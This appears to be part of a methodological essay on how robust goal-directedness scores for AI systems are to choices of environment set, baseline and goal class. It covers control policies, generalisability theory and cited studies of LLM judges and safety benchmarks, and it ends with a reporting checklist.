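Three environment sets, three goal classes, four baselines and two upper references give 72 specifications. With capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD), only the three environment sets need separate runs of the system, provided the logs record the outcomes relevant to each goal class. Changing the goal class then means rescoring the same logs, and changing the baseline or upper reference means putting different numbers into the formula.

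### Two systems and four specifications

Suppose an evaluator wants to test the claim that system A is more goal-directed than system B. There are two environment sets and two baselines, and both systems have the same upper reference. The average returns are:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper reference | 100 | 50 |
| Random baseline | 20 | 10 |
| Heuristic baseline | 60 | 30 |
| System A | 80 | 34 |
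| System B | 74 | 38 |

In set 1 with the random baseline, A's score is (80 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.75. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Specification | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, random baseline | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.075 |
| Set 1, heuristic baseline | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Set 2, random baseline | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Set 2, heuristic baseline | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

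Switching from the random baseline to the heuristic one lowers the score by 0.25, 0.40, 0.325 and 0.30 in the four comparisons, or 0.32 on average. Switching from environment set 1 to set 2 has a smaller effect, lowering the average score by 0.09, but it reverses the order of the systems.

The claim that A is more goal-directed holds in two specifications out of four, but this doesn't mean it has a 50% chance of being true. If the evaluator added a third environment set in which A leads with both baselines, the claim would hold in four out of six, although the systems would be the same. It is more informative to say that A leads in set 1 and B in set 2, whichever baseline is used. According to *IPMAN* (2026), scholars tend to prefer this kind of reading, which focuses on the specifications, to one that focuses on the distribution of estimates.

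Averages can be misleading too. Over the four specifications, A averages 0.51 and B averages 0.53, which is nearly a tie even though the systems' scores differ in every row. The near-tie depends on giving both sets equal weight. With either baseline, A has the higher average if set 1 gets more than 57% of the weight.

A variance decomposition, which divides the variation among the eight scores between its sources, shows that the choice with the largest effect on the scores can differ from the one that matters most for ranking the systems. The baseline accounts for 78% of the variation, the average difference between A and B for 0.3%, and the change in that difference between the environment sets for 13%. A claim about ranking depends only on the parts that involve a difference between the systems, and the environment set accounts for nearly nine-tenths of those.

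A different claim can depend on a different choice. The claim that both systems score at least 0.6 is true with the random baseline and false with the heuristic baseline, whichever of the two environment sets is used. An evaluator making that claim should focus more on the choice of baseline than on the choice between those sets.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* compared 4,392 specifications and found that no single choice separated those with a positive effect from those with a negative one. The sign of the effect depended on combinations of choices. Evaluators should therefore check pairs of choices as well as each choice separately.

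### What the control policies add

The example shows how the scores change, but not whether they distinguish goal-directed behaviour from other behaviour. To check that, the evaluator needs at least three control policies: one that acts randomly, one that follows a script written to pursue the goal, and one that repeats a fixed habit regardless of the goal. Suppose the scripted policy gets a return of 96 in set 1 and 48 in set 2, and the fixed habit gets 52 and 12.

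| Control policy | Set 1, random baseline | Set 1, heuristic baseline | Set 2, random baseline | Set 2, heuristic baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Fixed habit | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| Scripted goal-seeker | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The scripted policy scores near the top everywhere, as it should. But the fixed habit scores 0.40 in set 1 with the random baseline, so a policy can raise its score in set 1 without pursuing the goal. A leads B only in this set, so the evaluator should check whether A has a similar habit before treating its lead as evidence of goal-directedness.

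The goal class enters as a third factor, which doubles the number of specifications to eight. Suppose the evaluator compares two classes, one with only the stated goal and one with 20 candidate goals. For each candidate, the evaluator calculates GD using the returns, baseline and upper reference for that goal, and then keeps the highest score. In set 1 with the random baseline, the results might be:

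| Policy | Stated goal only | Best of 20 goals |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| System B | 0.675 | 0.80 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Fixed habit | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Scripted goal-seeker | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Both systems seem more goal-directed with the larger class of goals. But the fixed habit's score rises much more than theirs, because one of the 20 goals happens to fit it. A's lead over the habit falls from 0.35 to 0.04, so the score hardly separates A from a policy that ignores the stated goal.

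To see this, the evaluator has to score the controls under the same goal class as the systems. If the habit kept its 0.40 for the stated goal while A was given the best of its 20 scores, A would seem to lead by 0.42. The controls also need the same number of runs as the systems, because the random policy's 0.06 comes from luck, and luck raises the best of 20 scores more when there are fewer runs.

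Another useful control is to compare a system with a second copy of itself. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied benchmarks in which one language model grades the answers of others. For twelve of the graded systems, Anand generated two further sets of answers with identical settings, so the true difference between the sets in each pair was exactly zero. If two copies of A differed by 0.075, A's lead of 0.075 over B would be little evidence of a real difference between A and B.

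Using copies also helps avoid counting the same evidence twice. All the specifications in one environment set reuse the same runs, so a few lucky runs can put A ahead in all of them. In the example, the four specifications contain only two separate comparisons between the systems. With a shared upper reference, the choice of baseline can't change which system scores higher, so agreement between the two baselines adds no evidence about that.

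### Noise and dependence need different remedies

Sampling error comes from observing a limited number of runs. Suppose returns in set 1 have a standard deviation of 20 across runs, and the evaluator runs each system 100 times. A's lead of 6 points then has a standard error of 2.8, so chance could explain it, but only barely. In set 2, where the standard deviation is 10, B's lead of 4 points has a standard error of 1.4.

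With 10,000 runs, both standard errors would be a tenth as large. The evaluator would then be almost certain that A leads in set 1 and B leads in set 2. But they would be no closer to knowing which system is more goal-directed overall, because more runs reduce noise without reducing the scores' dependence on the environment set.

The evaluator can tell the two apart by repeating each specification unchanged. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) did this with GPT-4.1 as the judge of two models' answers to 500 prompts, using eight versions of the judging instructions. Rerunning the default version changed the outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts, although the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100.

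Instructions that put accuracy first gave a different outcome from the default on 26.9% of prompts. But rerunning the two versions without edits changed the outcome on 21.2% and 19.3% of prompts, or about 20.2% on average, so the new instructions added only 6.7 percentage points. Without the reruns, Yorke would have overestimated the instructions' effect fourfold. Asking for a verdict without reasoning had a much larger effect, changing outcomes on 28.2 points more of the prompts than reruns did.

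Repeated judgments show how consistent a judge is only if the model generates each one afresh. Anand found that a service between the researcher and the models was storing responses, and 99.8% of the repeated judgments were initially copies of earlier ones. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

### Generalisability theory

Generalisability theory can be used to calculate how much each source of variation affects a score and what to do about it. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, describe it as a theory of the multifaceted errors of behavioural measurement. They trace it to a 1963 article by the psychologists Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser. Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, note that most researchers date it to a 1972 monograph, but that most of the work behind it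 dates from the 1960s.

Generalizability theory defines a person's universe score as their average score over all the observations an evaluator would accept. Nobody can make all those observations, so the evaluator needs to know how well a few of them represent the rest. In education, the evaluator is usually measuring a person, and the raters or test questions are sources of error. When the evaluator is measuring the goal-directedness of an AI system, the environments are one source of error.

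In the simplest case, the evaluator runs every system n_r times in each of n_e environment sets. The reliability of the differences between systems is

G = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_se/n_e + σ²_r/(n_e × n_r))

where σ²_s is the variance between the systems' universe scores, σ²_se measures how much their relative positions change from one environment set to another, and σ²_r is the variance between repeated runs. G runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often treat 0.8 as acceptable.

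Suppose the three variances are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.08.

| Design | Runs per system | G |
|---|---|---|
| 2 environment sets, 10 runs in each | 20 | 0.42 |
| 2 environment sets, 1,000 runs in each | 2,000 | 0.50 |
| 10 environment sets, 2 runs in each | 20 | 0.63 |

Spreading 20 runs over ten environment sets works better than spreading 2,000 runs over two. With two sets, G cannot exceed 0.50, because adding runs doesn't reduce the term σ²_se/n_e.

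Anand found the same kind of ceiling with language-model judges. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, a single judge scoring answers on a common scale of 0 to 5 could not reach a reliability of 0.8, however many questions it judged. The ceiling was 0.60 when the analysis included nine judges, one of them deliberately weak, and 0.798 when it included only six current ones. The reliability of a score therefore also depends on which observations the evaluator counts as acceptable.

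Repeated runs can have limited value even without a judge. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 for models on a coding benchmark. This means that differences between tasks account for 59% to 95% of the variance, so repeating the runs could remove at most the remaining 5% to 41%.

Some choices don't belong in an error bar. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats test items and prompt wordings as random samples from a larger population, but the model and its temperature setting as deliberate choices. Averaging over more samples reduces the error from random sampling. For deliberate choices, Messing recommends reporting how the result changes under the alternatives.

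This distinction is useful for goal-directedness scores. If the environments are a sample of the situations a system will meet, the variation between them should widen the confidence interval. The choice of baseline is different, because comparing a system with random play measures something different from comparing it with a heuristic, and a score against a randomly drawn baseline isn't useful. In the example, the evaluator should report the scores for the two baselines separately instead of giving their average with an error of ±0.16.

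Leaving out variation that belongs in the interval can make a result look far too precise. In Messing's tests on safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. The usual intervals also became less reliable as the number of items grew, because they shrank while the error from the choice of judge and prompt stayed the same.

A small pilot can show which choices deserve the most effort. In Messing's safety test, differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, at 120 times the cost, would cut it by only another 5%. On MMLU, which needs no judge, most of the variance came from the questions, so an evaluator can't assume that the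 choice that mattered most in one test will matter most in another.

### A robust result can still be misleading

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the largest of these applications to AI safety, tested six language models on four safety benchmarks. Each model answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which are programs that organise several calls to a model. This gave 60,112 scored answers after exclusions. Gringras preregistered the hypotheses and a list of 29 choices that could affect the analysis.

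One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part and then combines the answers. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points. To check this result, Gringras varied which benchmarks and models to include and how to count unreadable answers. The drop was significant in all 18 specifications. In a broader exploratory check, 249 of 256 specifications showed a drop, which was significant in 233.

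The result for a scaffold that used a second agent as a critic was much less stable. The main analysis found a drop of 0.8 points, but 74.2% of the specifications in the exploratory check showed a significant improvement. Anyone who saw only one of these analyses could easily have misjudged how settled the question was.

Even the stable result isn't clear evidence that map-reduce makes models less safe. When the scaffold split multiple-choice questions, it usually left out the answer options, so the model answered without seeing them. In a follow-up test, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of the five models and none for the fifth. All 18 specifications had used data with the same flaw, so their agreement couldn't reveal it, because a multiverse analysis tests only the choices that the evaluator thought to vary.

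Specification analysis also misses plain mistakes. In a side experiment, it missed one such mistake, in which the scoring program counted the pronoun "I" in longer answers as a choice of option I. The gap between two scaffolds was 48 points with this error and 15 after Gringras fixed it. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers. A scripted control that gave correct answers in full sentences would probably have exposed it too.

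The same study contains a real case like that of A and B. On 70 questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), GPT-5.2 gave non-sycophantic answers 57.1% of the time in multiple-choice form, compared with 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the models wrote their own answers, Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0%. The two forms used different scoring methods, so the reversal could come from the scoring as well as from the models.

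Gringras also calculated a reliability coefficient of 0.251 for the overall safety score, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The calculation covered only five models, which is too few to estimate how much models differ in general. With two systems, such as A and B, the coefficient would be almost useless, so the evaluator should report the differences between them directly.

### What to report

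Most evaluations of language models leave out much of this information. Anand audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers ran their evaluation more than once. Goal-directedness studies tend to vary some choices and fix the others. For example, Arghal and colleagues varied the mazes but tested only one model, and Everitt and colleagues varied the tasks but always used random play as the baseline.

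A report on a goal-directedness score should include:

- the exact claim, and whether the evaluator fixed it before seeing the results
- the options for each choice, the reasons for including them, and any combinations left out
- the raw returns of the systems, baselines and upper references
- the scores of the control policies in every specification
- the lowest, median and highest score for each system, and the specifications in which the claim fails
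- the number of runs, and how much the scores changed when the evaluator repeated them unchanged
- any departures from the original plan

The last item matters even for careful researchers. Gringras planned to run between 1,000 and 2,000 specifications but ran 18 in the main check and 384 in the exploratory one, and listed the change as a deviation from the plan.

Several signs suggest that a score is fragile:

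- Changing one defensible choice reverses the conclusion.
- The published specification gives an unusual result. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) tried 3,072 ways of analysing the data from one published study, and only six reproduced its findings.
- A fixed habit scores almost as high as the system.
- Two copies of the same system differ by as much as the two systems in the comparison.
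- The claim holds in most specifications only because many of them are nearly identical.
- Dropping one environment set changes the result a lot. Gringras's reliability coefficient, for instance, rose from 0.25 to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark.
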